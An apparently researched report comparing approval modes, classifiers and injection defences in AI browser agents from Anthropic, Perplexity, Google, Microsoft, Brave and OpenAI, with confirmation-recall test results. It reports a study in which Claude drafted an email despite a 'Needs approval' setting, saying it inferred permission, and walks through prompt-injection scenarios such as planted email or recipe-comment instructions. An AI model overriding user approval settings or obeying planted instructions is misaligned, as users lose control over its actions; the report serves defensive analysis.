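The older design dates from 24 November 2025, when Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max subscription, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Claude writes a plan that lists the websites it intends to use and describes its approach. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. Once the user approves, Claude works alone within the plan, but it has to ask again before it uses another website, departs from the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. Anthropic still uses this design in what it calls the classic side panel.

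A plan gives the user one question to read, before Claude has seen much that an attacker could have written. Claude may have seen some, since it takes a screenshot of the active tab when the panel opens. The list of websites also sets a definite limit that the user can understand. But the user is agreeing to a reply that Claude hasn't written yet, which is why OpenAI advises developers to ask late.

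In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the panel for most subscribers with a session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs on Anthropic's servers and can also use files and linked accounts. In the new panel Claude may ask a question or two about what the user wants, and then it requests approval before each action instead of writing a plan for approval. The user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". After denying an action, the user can suggest another way or give up on that part of the task.

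Here the user does the checking and can see the page as it is when the prompt appears. However, one of the prompt's three buttons, "Allow all for this website", turns off most of the checking for the current site. Anyone who clicks it on the first prompt has in effect granted a site permission, and will then be asked there only about the protected actions. Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, describes this option as approving "one site at a time", which is probably closer to how people use it than "before each action".

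### Automatic approval

The Cowork side panel starts in the second mode, "Automatically approve". Claude works through the task without asking about each step, and software checks its actions before they run. If the user switches modes, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares what Claude is about to do, such as opening a new website or typing text into a page, with what the user originally asked for. Anthropic usually describes this automatic action screening as Claude reviewing its own actions, which makes it sound as though the same model checks its own work.

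Other detectors, called probes, scan the content that comes back from the browser. When a probe finds a likely injection, it warns Claude to be suspicious of the content and to check with the user if needed. Claude still decides whether to ask, and it may already have read the attack. The classifier can stop an action whether or not Claude is suspicious.

The classifier came from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the classifier reviews each action for signs of mass deletion, theft of sensitive data or malicious code. Safe actions go ahead, and when the classifier blocks an action, Claude has to find another approach. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. The browser version works similarly. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after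 repeated blocks it goes back to requesting approval for every step.

Most questions in this mode should therefore come after something has gone wrong. That makes them rare, so users may read them more carefully. They are also harder to answer than "shall I place this order?", because the user has to work out whether Claude is misbehaving or the classifier has blocked something harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions and may let risky ones through when the user's intention is ambiguous or it lacks context.

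Comparing actions with the original request should work well against many prompt injections, since the attacker usually wants something the user never mentioned. It should work less well on ordinary mistakes. If the user asks for a reply to Sam and Claude picks the wrong Sam, the action still appears to match the request. The comparison also depends on how much detail the user gave. A request to deal with the inbox and do whatever seems necessary gives the classifier almost nothing to compare an action with.

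The classifier has access to the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy in its record of the check. The screenshot gives the classifier context that Google's User Alignment Critic lacks, but it could also expose the classifier to the same planted text that misled Claude. Before releasing the check, Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past it. Anthropic still tells people to stay close, or return to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name.

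Anthropic's documents differ on how much the classifier checks. The permissions guide and the safety guide describe a review of every action. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check before anything consequential, such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. Perhaps the check runs on every action but matters only for consequential ones. If it skips the rest, it would have the same gap for typed data as Operator's last-step rule.

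### Skipping approvals

In the third mode, "Skip all approvals" (formerly "Act without asking"), Claude doesn't pause to ask and no software checks its actions. Anthropic recommends it only when the user completely trusts every action, file and app involved in the task, as well as every connector, a direct link that lets Claude act in a service such as Gmail or Slack without clicking on web pages. That standard is hard to meet in a browser, even on well-known sites.

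Some protection should remain without questions or the action check, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse planted instructions, scans untrusted content as it comes in, and blocks certain kinds of sites.

This mode has no classifier to block actions, so it never falls back to manual approval. The user finds out about a mistake by watching it happen in the browser or by seeing its consequences.

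Anthropic may be phasing out Skip mode. In September 2026 it began merging Cowork with ordinary chat, and subscribers with the merged version can choose only between Auto and Manual, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Auto is the default for individual and Team subscribers, and Manual for Enterprise customers. The extension's permissions guide still lists all three modes.

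### Rules for every mode

Anthropic also keeps two lists that apply whichever mode the user picks. Claude needs explicit permission to do any of the following:

- change permission settings
- grant authorizations
- enter potentially sensitive information into a website
- delete anything permanently, which includes emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages

It may not do the following at all, even if the user agrees:

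- make purchases or other financial transactions
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or identity data
- download files from untrusted sources
- give investment or financial advice
- trade shares or make other investments
- modify system files
- carry out instructions from emails or web content

The last prohibition, which bans acting on prompt injections, is different from the others. Software could in principle recognise a payment or a new account from the action itself, but clicking "Send" looks the same whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. Claude can follow the rule only as far as it can tell whose instruction it is acting on. The rule also fits poorly with legitimate office work, much of which consists of doing what an email asks.

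The lists are hard to reconcile with Skip mode. Anthropic writes in the same guide that Claude needs explicit permission for the first four actions regardless of mode, but also that Claude doesn't pause to ask in Skip mode. It doesn't explain which rule takes precedence. Skip mode may remove only routine questions, much as the 2025 autonomous mode kept some safeguards for very sensitive actions. Anthropic may also count a clear instruction at the start of a task as explicit permission, so Claude wouldn't need to stop.

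The lists' reliability also depends on whether software outside the model enforces them or Claude merely follows them. For desktop control, Anthropic says that similar limits are part of how it trains and instructs Claude, and that they aren't absolute. If the browser rules work the same way, an attack that fooled the model in Skip mode could get past them. Users are safer assuming that Skip mode won't ask them anything.

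Anthropic's safety guide has a shorter list of prohibitions that doesn't quite match its permissions guide. The shorter list bans Claude from trading shares, bypassing CAPTCHAs, collecting images of faces and "inputting sensitive data", but the permissions guide allows that last action if the user agrees. The safety guide says elsewhere that Claude asks for confirmation before entering sensitive information, so the ban is probably a loose summary. Still, someone who read only the list would wrongly think Claude couldn't type their medical details into a form even with their permission.

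### What has moved since 2025

| Action | At launch, August 2025 | Help pages, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing or sending a message | Claude asks | On neither list, so it depends on the mode |
| Making a purchase | Claude asks | Prohibited |
| Sharing personal data | Claude asks | Claude asks in every mode; card and identity data prohibited |
| Opening a financial site | Blocked | Claude asks |
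| Deleting something permanently | Not among the published examples | Claude asks in every mode |

Anthropic now prohibits Claude from making purchases, which it previously could make after asking the user, but the company's marketing still describes the old rule. According to the product page, Claude waits for the user before making purchases or taking financial actions. Anthropic made the same promise when it introduced the Cowork side panel. The extension's Chrome Web Store listing also gives purchases as an example of something Claude asks about first.

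The permissions guide is more detailed, and Anthropic edited its list of prohibitions after August 2026 without lifting this one, so the ban is probably the real policy. If so, a customer who believes the marketing and sends Claude shopping should find that it stops before paying, which is annoying but much better than an unexpected purchase.

Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletion in every mode in August 2026, but by November it allowed Claude to delete permanently with the user's permission. The new rule fits one of the uses Anthropic advertises, in which Claude lists marketing emails for the user to review before deleting them in bulk. It also means that a user who carelessly approves a deletion can now lose everything in their inbox.

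Anthropic's extension used to block financial sites. Claude can now open them with the user's permission, although Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. Because Claude asks before opening the site, the user can't tell from the request what Claude will do there, so protection against a mistaken transfer has to come from the ban on transactions.

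In 2025 Anthropic listed publishing first among the actions Claude would ask about, but neither of the current lists mentions publishing or sending messages. In the default mode, the classifier now decides whether a message goes out and prompts the user only if it finds a problem. Emails are very hard to take back, and for many users, sending them is probably the most common consequential task they give Claude. Anthropic advises returning to manual approval for such work, which leaves users to notice that the default no longer always asks first.

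### Control of the desktop

On 23 March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude control of the user's desktop in Cowork and Claude Code, as a research preview. Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and controls the desktop only when neither will do, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

Claude asks for approval before it uses each application, much as OpenAI's Codex does. Users can add applications to a blocklist, and Anthropic blocks some sensitive ones by default, including investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows and also asks before taking over the full screen for the first time in a session.

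Once the user has allowed a program, far fewer checks apply. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that Claude clicks and types on the desktop without the permission checks that cover other Cowork tools. Cowork normally requires the user to click "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes a file, but this requirement doesn't cover desktop control. Claude can also reach files outside the folders the user has connected, because an allowed program can open files anywhere. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link can open in a browser the user never approved. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing that browser window but can't stop the link from opening.

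Anthropic scans for signs of prompt injection while Claude uses the desktop and trains Claude to avoid transferring funds or deleting files. Users therefore depend heavily on the model on the desktop, where it has the most access. Anthropic advises them to keep banking and healthcare programs out of Claude's reach, and hasn't offered desktop use to companies on the Team and Enterprise plans.

### Answering an email in three modes

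Suppose a colleague, Maria, emails a user to ask for the signed copy of a contract. The user opens the Cowork side panel next to their webmail and tells Claude to reply with it attached. They have connected the folder that holds the file but haven't linked their email account through a connector, so Claude works in the web page.

In Manual mode, Claude would ask before opening Maria's email, and again before it clicked "Reply", typed the text, attached the file and clicked "Send". The request before "Send" is the useful one, because by then the user can see the recipient, the message and the file name. A user who chose "Allow this time only" every time would get that request, but one who chose "Allow all for this website" at the start might not, since sending isn't one of the protected actions.

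Claude might ask separately about the attachment. Anthropic lists downloads among the protected actions but doesn't mention uploads. A contract containing a home address and a salary could reasonably count as sensitive information entering a page, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this covers attaching a file. In the classic panel, the user would instead approve a plan listing the webmail site and the steps, and Claude could then write and send the reply without showing it to them first.

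In Auto mode the user would probably see no questions, because typing a reply to Maria, attaching a contract and sending it all match the request. If the folder also held an unsigned draft and Claude attached that instead, the classifier might well miss it, and the user would learn of the mistake from Maria.

The classifier has more evidence if an attacker has planted a request in the email thread, such as one to send a second document to an outside address. The user didn't ask for this, so the classifier should block the action. Claude would then finish the reply without sending the second document or ask the user what to do.

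An innocent addition could cause the same block. Maria might have asked for her manager to be copied, while the user's instruction mentioned only Maria. A person would probably recognise the manager's name and agree, but the classifier has only the request and the screen contents to go on.

In Skip mode, Claude would go through the same steps, but no check would compare them to the request. Claude would send the wrong attachment, as it did in Auto mode. Only the scan of incoming content and Claude's own training could stop the attacker's request. If the contract contained bank details, the rules for every mode would seem to require Claude to ask the user, but the description of Skip mode rules out asking.

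If the user has linked their email account through a connector, Claude would normally use that instead of the web page. The user can set each of the connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". If sending is set to "Needs approval", Claude asks first in Manual mode, makes the decision itself in Auto mode, and sends the email in Skip mode despite the setting.

With sending set to "Always allow", even Manual mode sends the email without asking. Auto mode is less clear. According to Anthropic's introduction to Cowork, Claude decides about tools that write or delete, even when the user always allows them. According to Anthropic's safety guide for the same product, such tools go unscreened unless the connector marks them as destructive. Sending an email is a write action, but the connector's makers may not have marked it as destructive. Depending on which document is right,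 either the classifier checks the reply to Maria before it is sent or nothing does. Only "Blocked" prevents sending in all three modes.

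## How Perplexity Comet and other AI browsers decide when to ask

The AI search company Perplexity released its Comet browser to a limited group of users in July 2025 and to all Mac and Windows users in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). An assistant in the browser's side panel can click, type and open pages for the user. Like the agent in Atlas, it works inside accounts the user has signed in to, including email and online banking, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*.

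### Comet before and after November 2025

In its first months, Comet seems to have rarely asked users for approval. Testers for the AI Agent Index never saw it pause for approval, so they couldn't choose between the top two levels of their autonomy scale. The index's *Comet* entry lists the approvals it requires as "Not applicable". Users could follow Comet's reasoning and each of its actions in the side panel, and could pause or stop it at any time.

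Testers who never reached a checkout page wouldn't have seen a checkout prompt, so their experience doesn't prove that Comet had none. But TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* also suggests a change, since it presents asking for permission before acting in the browser as new.

Perplexity had reason to make that change because Brave, a rival browser maker, had shown in August 2025 that text on a web page could misdirect Comet. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* argued that an agent should get the user's confirmation right before sending any email, whatever the user had agreed to earlier. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, written soon after the browser became free, also warned staff that Comet could carry out whole workflows without the controls an organisation needs.

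Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, announced new controls for Comet on 14 November 2025, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes them most fully. When a task calls for browsing, users can browse themselves, let Comet browse once, or let it browse whenever it decides it needs to. Comet also pauses to ask before high-risk steps, such as logging in, opening personal accounts and completing purchases. ICAI doesn't list sending an email as an example, although it may well count.

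Perplexity compared Comet's pauses for confirmation to the judgment of a trusted human aide, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. If the comparison is accurate, the model decides which steps are serious enough to require confirmation.

According to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), Comet needs approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data, and then remembers the choice until the task ends. Anthropic's standing permission instead applies to a website and lasts until the user revokes it. A permission that expires is safer for users who forget what they have allowed, but during the task it may also cover sites they never considered, including those a planted instruction sends the agent to.

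### Company controls and credits in 2026

Perplexity launched Comet Enterprise on 17 March 2026, in an announcement that longform.social quotes. Its *Comet for Enterprise* help page lists website restrictions and action approvals among the things an administrator controls.

Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, a Perplexity help article, explains how these work. An administrator can turn off browser control for the whole organisation. A milder option is to leave it on and remove the "Always Allow" choice, so that staff have to consent case by case before Comet clicks, navigates or fills in a form. The administrator can also give each web domain one of these settings:

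- Browser Control, which lets Comet read the site and act on it
- Read Only, which lets Comet view the site and do nothing else there
- No Access

Domain settings override the general ones, so a company can allow the agent on its own sales system and nowhere else. But if an administrator switches the assistant off in the general settings, perhaps after an incident, it stays on for any domain that still has its own permission.

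If a company sets its webmail to Read Only, Comet can't send or delete anything there, but it can still read a message and type the contents into a site where it has Browser Control. To keep its mail private, the company needs either to set webmail to No Access or to put tight limits on every other domain.

In September 2026 Perplexity started requiring credits for Perplexity Computer, its separate agent service, before Comet will control the browser. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that paying subscribers complained. The change affected who could use the agent but had no obvious effect on when it asks for confirmation.

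The AI Agent Index also found little safety documentation from Perplexity. It found a programme that pays people who report security flaws and a description of defences against prompt injection, but no safety framework, no isolation of the agent from the rest of the browser, and no results from internal safety tests. It also found no outside testing, but that entry is wrong or out of date, because Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that the security firm did before launch. Perplexity says it closed the gaps the auditors found.

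### Chrome: rules about where data can go

Google's answer to the webmail problem is to limit which sites the agent can take information from and where it can put it. Parker calls these limits Agent Origin Sets. An origin is, roughly, one website's address as the browser understands it, and browsers already stop one origin's scripts from reading another's pages. An agent undermines that rule, because it can read a page on one site and type what it read into another. The design restores some of the separation as follows:

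1. The user gives the agent a task, such as collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another.
2. When the agent proposes using a site, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The gating function never sees web content, so a page can't argue its own case.
3. A relevant site goes on one of two lists. The agent can read the sites on the first and can both read and act on the sites on the second.
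4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model. If a page contains an embedded frame from an unrelated advertiser, the model doesn't see the frame.
5. Information can move only from the sites on these lists to the sites where the agent is allowed to act.

None of this requires the user to answer a question. Google had not built all of it when it published the design in December 2025. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act, and Parker expected to adjust the gating to reduce friction. Until there is also a list of sites the agent may read, a hijacked agent can read more than the task needs, although it still has fewer places to send what it reads.

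An agent can also leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it. Google's Chrome has a fixed rule to prevent this, which allows addresses the model generates only if they are known and public. OpenAI treats opening such an address as a disclosure that needs the user's consent. Google's rule seems better here, because few users would notice their own phone number in a long address.

The User Alignment Critic, the second model that judges each action without seeing the page, also usually rejects actions without involving the user. It sends its reason to the planning model, which tries something else. Chrome may hand control back to the user only after repeated failures. A separate classifier checks every page for planted instructions while the agent works, and blocks actions based on content it flags as an attack.

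Chrome still asks for confirmation at certain points, but some of these checks are guaranteed more firmly than others. The check for banks and medical sites, described earlier, compares an address with a list. The user must also agree before the agent signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, and the browser can enforce this because the model has no direct access to the passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". The agent then either gets permission or asks the user to do the last step. In Google's illustration, the agent has put T-shirts in a cart and stops at payment, showing a button marked "Take over task".

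Google Cloud describes the same critic and site limits for Chrome's "auto browse" feature, and says that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly. Parker more cautiously calls prompt injection an open challenge, presents the critic as one of several layers, and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach. His account is more credible, because an attacker who makes a harmful action look relevant to the task may still get it past the critic.

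### Google's tool for developers

Google lets developers build their own agents on its Gemini models. The Decoder reported that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in 2025, a safety service reviewed every proposed action, and developers could add further rules in the model's instructions. For the Gemini 3 models, Google's *Computer Use* guide sorts the company's own checks into seven categories: financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication, account creation, changes to files and data, consent banners, and legal agreements.

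Google may ask the user to confirm a payment or block it outright, but it requires the user to take over when a cookie banner appears. This makes Google stricter than Anthropic about cookies, probably more because of consent law than because of harm.

Developers can turn off some of the categories. For instance, the developer of an agent that archives old log files can disable the data modification category so that the agent doesn't ask about every file. According to *Gemini Docs* (2026) by Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes to documentation, Google added a note on 25 June 2026 that disabling a category is only a preference and that the service may still require confirmation. Applications therefore need to be able to ask for confirmation even when their developers have tried to turn confirmations off.

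Google's service can only send a verdict. The developer's program has to show the question to the user and report back that they agreed. Google's sample code makes this easy to get wrong. The main loop in the guide carries out whatever action the model returns without reading the verdict. The code that reads it comes much later, and the function that is supposed to ask the user just prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". That function is plainly a placeholder, but if a developer pastes it in unchanged, the agent approves everything and Google receives the same acknowledgement as if a person had clicked yes.

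Google also leaves prompt injection scanning off unless the developer turns it on. When it is on, it checks screenshots for planted instructions and blocks execution if it finds any, again without asking the user.

The guide includes sample confirmation rules for the model's instructions. They require the agent to ask before logging in to any account, downloading a file, sending a message, moving money or handling health and government records. For most of these actions, the agent should first do all the preparation, including filling in the form, and stop before the final click. This is close to Operator's last-step rule and, like that rule, lets the agent type data into a form before asking. OpenAI has since closed this gap in its own advice to developers.

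The sample is also confusing about forbidden actions. It bans the agent from accepting terms of service or solving CAPTCHAs, but then tells it to ask the user to confirm before doing so. This could mean that the user must do these things, or that the agent may do them once the user agrees.

### Edge: approved sites and a check for drift

Microsoft released a preview of Actions in Edge, its browser agent, on 23 October 2025. The agent's main control was a curated list of websites. In Balanced, the default setting, the agent could work on listed sites without asking but needed the user's approval for any other site. In Strict, it needed approval for every site, according to Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025).

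With a curated list, users don't have to judge sites they already know, but they rely on Microsoft's judgment instead. The list protects against fake shops and obscure malicious pages, but much less against a malicious comment planted on a popular site.

Microsoft therefore added checks during the task. A second model checks for signs that the agent has drifted from the user's request, and if it finds any, Edge pauses the agent and asks the user whether to continue. Microsoft's screenshot shows the question: Wikipedia's English site "might not be related to this action. Should I continue?" The question is sensible because users know what they asked for and can recognise the site's name, but it would be better if it also explained why the agent was trying to open the site. Edge also stops for permission when the context looks sensitive, as with email, banking and health.

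In the preview, Edge also blocked the agent from downloading anything, opening the file picker, launching other programs, changing browser settings, giving sites access to the camera, or using saved passwords and other autofill data. Unlike confirmation prompts, these limits prevent unwanted actions without relying on the user's attention, but they also rule out ordinary tasks such as attaching a document to an email.

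The feature is now called Browse with Copilot, and Microsoft was rolling it out to Premium subscribers in the United States when it wrote its 2026 support page, *Browse with Copilot*. The page describes a third setting, Light, which lets Copilot act on most sites without asking. When Copilot needs access to a site, the user can choose "Always allow", "Allow once" (for one action) or "Cancel".

Separately from these site permissions, Copilot asks for the user's "attention and supervision" when it buys or books something, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. On banking and email sites, it asks the user to watch or take control. Supervision could mean a prompt with a yes button or something like OpenAI's old watch mode, and Microsoft doesn't make clear whether "Always allow" or Light affects it. Copilot asks the user to take over the tab to enter personal details and payment information.

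Copilot still can't reach saved passwords or the browser's wallet, but it can use the browser's cookies, so it is already signed in to the same sites as the user. Microsoft sensibly suggests deleting all cookies first or starting a new browser profile, but few people are likely to do either.

### Brave: no questions about sites

Brave separates its agent from the user's everyday accounts by default, a step Microsoft leaves to its users. The agent, part of the Leo assistant, works only in a new browser profile with its own cookies and logins. It is off until the user enables an experimental setting, and since May 2026 it has been available in the ordinary version of the browser as well as the test builds.

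Brave decided against asking for permission site by site. It argues that repeated, uninformative prompts train people to ignore warnings, and that it should ask only about actions that look risky. A second model, the alignment checker, identifies those actions by comparing Brave's instructions, the user's request and the agent's proposed action. Like Google's critic, it doesn't receive the web page directly.

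When Google's critic rejects an action, the agent has to find another way, whereas when Brave's checker flags one, the user sees a warning and can allow the action anyway. Brave's approach lets the user approve a harmless action that was wrongly flagged, but an attack that fooled the agent and was caught by the checker can still succeed if the user allows it.

Brave admits that the checker doesn't guarantee safety. The checker reads what the agent writes, which a malicious page can influence, so an attacker can try to influence the checker through the agent. Google's critic has some version of this problem too, since the action description it receives also comes from a model that has read the page.

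An ordinary consequential action, such as a purchase the user asked for, matches the request, so the checker has nothing to flag. On its support page, Brave promises prompts for sensitive actions "that might have been injected by an attacker", not for all sensitive actions. When Brave criticised Comet, it wanted a confirmation before every email, regardless of the task, but it doesn't seem to have included that rule in its own published design. The separate profile reduces the danger because it starts without a mailbox. But the profile and its logins remain after the user closes the window, so if the user signs in to webmail there once, the agent can also reach that mailbox in later tasks.

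On the support page, Brave also addresses users whose agent keeps asking for permission. It tells them this is expected for sensitive actions and advises them to check what the agent is trying to do. So the prompts may not be as rare as Brave intended.

### Groceries from a recipe page

Suppose a user finds a recipe on a small cooking blog and asks the agent to order the ingredients from a large supermarket where they have an account.

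Comet would first ask whether the assistant may do the browsing. It would then read the recipe and look for the items, pausing for login and payment. In Edge on the Balanced setting, the blog would probably need the user's approval because it is obscure, but the supermarket's site probably wouldn't. The user would already be signed in, and Copilot would ask for supervision before buying.

Chrome would ask for confirmation if it had to sign in with a saved password, and would try to stop at the payment page. In Brave, the user would have to sign in to the supermarket's site in the agent's own profile. Brave doesn't promise to ask before paying, but its examples stop at loading the cart and checking promotional codes, so it may expect the user to pay.

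Suppose someone plants an instruction in the comments under the recipe that tells the agent to go to an unrelated site and hand over the user's details, and the agent follows it. Chrome would check whether the site is relevant to buying groceries and should refuse to open it. The user might never learn of the attack unless they read the log of the agent's steps. Edge should detect the same mismatch but ask the user whether to continue. Brave's checker should warn the user and ask for permission.

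Comet is harder to predict. The user has already given permission for the task, and visiting another page isn't a login or a purchase. The result would depend on whether Perplexity detects the planted instructions and whether the model still treats disclosing personal details as sensitive.

These checks cannot easily distinguish a harmless detour from a harmful one. If the supermarket doesn't stock an ingredient in the recipe, the agent may try a specialist shop, which is a new site the user never mentioned. Edge and Brave can resolve this by asking the user one easy question. Chrome's gating function has to decide without asking the user, and if it is too strict, the agent abandons an errand the user would have approved.

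### What the settings promise and what the agents do

Settings and help pages describe how a company intends its agent to behave. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington checked whether agents behaved as intended in some cases by using five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026.

In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that the request had been labelled as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove the tool. The draft did no harm because it was easy to delete, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked first.

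They also found that the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to reach the same mailbox through a direct link. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent was still supposed to confirm purchases and emails, so the lack of settings doesn't mean it never asked. OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with a cloud browser that asks about each new site.

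Codex did better because its automatic reviewer was off by default and users could see and change the setting, though only for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner conclude that the commercial agents tend to offer either a stream of prompts or an AI reviewer that users can't see into or control. They didn't test Chrome, Edge, Comet or Brave. Chrome's site limits and the abilities Edge withholds fit neither description, though users can't see much of how Chrome restricts its agent either.

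The table covers only consumer products. Each entry has the date of its source document, and "not documented" means that the document contains no information on the point. Perplexity's November 2025 entries come from press accounts of its announcement.

| Product and source | Who or what decides to ask | Actions that always prompt a question | Refused or left to the user | Can the user switch asking off? | Default |
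|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud browser, from its help pages | Late 2026: the model for important actions; the user's setting for new sites | Late 2026: bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Late 2026: typing passwords, which the user does in a secure form | Late 2026: for sites, yes; for important actions, no | Late 2026: asks about each new site, then about important actions |
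| Claude in Chrome, from Anthropic's help pages | Late 2026: a classifier in automatic mode; every action needs approval in manual mode | Late 2026: changing permissions, granting authorizations, entering sensitive data, deleting permanently | Late 2026: purchases, new accounts, card and identity data, investments | Late 2026: yes, by skipping approvals, though Anthropic's rules conflict on the four actions that always ask | Late 2026: automatic approval |
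| Comet, from ICAI, AlternativeTo and Morales | November 2025: the user's choice for browsing; Comet itself for high-risk steps | November 2025: logins, access to personal accounts, purchases | June 2026: actions on sites that an administrator makes Read Only or No Access | June 2026: yes, with "Always Allow", unless an administrator removes it; unclear for purchases | November 2025: asks before acting in the browser |
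| Chrome's agent, from Parker | December 2025: a fixed list for sensitive sites; the browser for saved passwords; models for other actions | December 2025: sensitive sites and saved-password logins; the agent "will try" for purchases and messages | December 2025: sites and actions that the checks judge irrelevant to the task | December 2025: not documented | December 2025: asks only at the points listed |
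| Browse with Copilot in Edge, from Microsoft and Microsoft | October 2025: a curated site list, and a second model that looks for drift | August 2026: purchases, bookings, emails and calendar deletions, by asking for "attention and supervision" | August 2026: adult and gambling sites; saved passwords, autofill and wallet | August 2026: for most sites, yes, with Light; for actions, not documented | October 2025: Balanced, which asks about sites not on the list |

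## Tests of whether the agent asks when it should

Michael and Roesner checked a few settings by hand. OpenAI has tested its own agents on a larger scale, mostly by measuring confirmation recall. Testers run the agent on tasks in which the policy requires it to ask for approval, and recall is the percentage of required cases in which it asks. Recall doesn't measure how often the agent asks needlessly, whether the prompt describes the action correctly, or what the user answers.

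### Operator's 92%

Without safeguards, Operator's model made five irreversible or possibly severe errors on 100 typical prompts. OpenAI then added confirmations and reported that they reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by approximately 90%. Taken at face value, that would lower the rate from one serious error in 20 tasks to one in 200. But 100 prompts is a small sample, and five errors are compatible with a true starting rate from about 2% to 11%, so the remaining risk could be from one serious error in 90 tasks to one in 600.

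OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at 90%. The number is close to Operator's recall, so the company may have assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about. That is plausible for the email to the wrong recipient, but less so for the medication reminder, where the user would have to notice a wrong date in an otherwise correct entry. The 90% is probably closer to the maximum benefit of confirmations than to the benefit Operator's users got.

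OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and measured recall, the share of tasks in which Operator asked for confirmation when it should have. Recall averaged 92%. There were about 30 tasks per category, and Operator failed to ask in roughly 50 tasks overall. OpenAI published only the average, which could hide large differences between categories. Recall would also average 92% if it were 100% in eighteen categories and 20% in the other two, and this would matter a great deal to users if one of those two was payments.

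### ChatGPT agent and the critical actions

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on its o3 reasoning model. According to OpenAI (2025), the new model's training included extra examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Two months later OpenAI published recall figures of 90.8% for the original version of Operator, 92.1% for the o3 version and 91.0% for ChatGPT agent.

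The differences between the models' scores are too small to mean much. The original Operator scored 92% in January and 90.8% in July, a change about as large as the gap between the models. The extra training examples may have helped a little, or not at all.

OpenAI added that 91.0% is an underestimate because a large fraction of ChatGPT agent's recorded failures were "false negatives", which presumably means the agent did ask and the grading missed it. OpenAI didn't give a corrected figure. If half the failures were grading errors, the true recall would be about 95.5%.

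For the first time, the company also reported the most serious actions separately:

- completing financial transactions: 100.0%
- editing permissions, such as who can open a shared document: 100.0%
- sending high-stakes messages: 99.9%

This answers the main worry about Operator's average. ChatGPT agent failed to ask almost only before less serious actions, where a sensible designer would prefer the failures to occur. But an action can do harm without necessarily counting as critical, such as deleting a calendar entry or sending a routine email to the wrong client.

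OpenAI had much less evidence on personal data. Its staff manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks where it might easily share something sensitive by mistake, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed such tasks a quarter of the time would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

OpenAI's refusal results also show why asking and refusing need separate tests. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, even if the user approved them. It refused 89% of them, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator. When the agent wrongly accepts such a task, the user can still stop it if the agent asks for confirmation. The agent's perfect recall on financial transactions suggests that it would usually have asked before moving the money, although OpenAI didn't report a test of refusals and confirmations together.

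### The new test from March 2026

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI started putting the confirmation policy in the model's instructions. It also replaced the test with what it called a new, improved version and reran older models on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported results from the new test in April, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) collected the results for seven models in July. The three GPT-5.6 models are Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

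| Share of cases in which each model asked | Payments | High-stakes messages | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The 2025 scores of 91% and 92% aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the tasks and perhaps the grading changed in between, and the old grading is known to have been too harsh. The difference between ChatGPT agent's 91% and GPT-5.4's 94% therefore doesn't show that OpenAI improved recall. Scores within the table are safer to compare. Those for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are the same in the March and July cards, so the test probably didn't change during those months.

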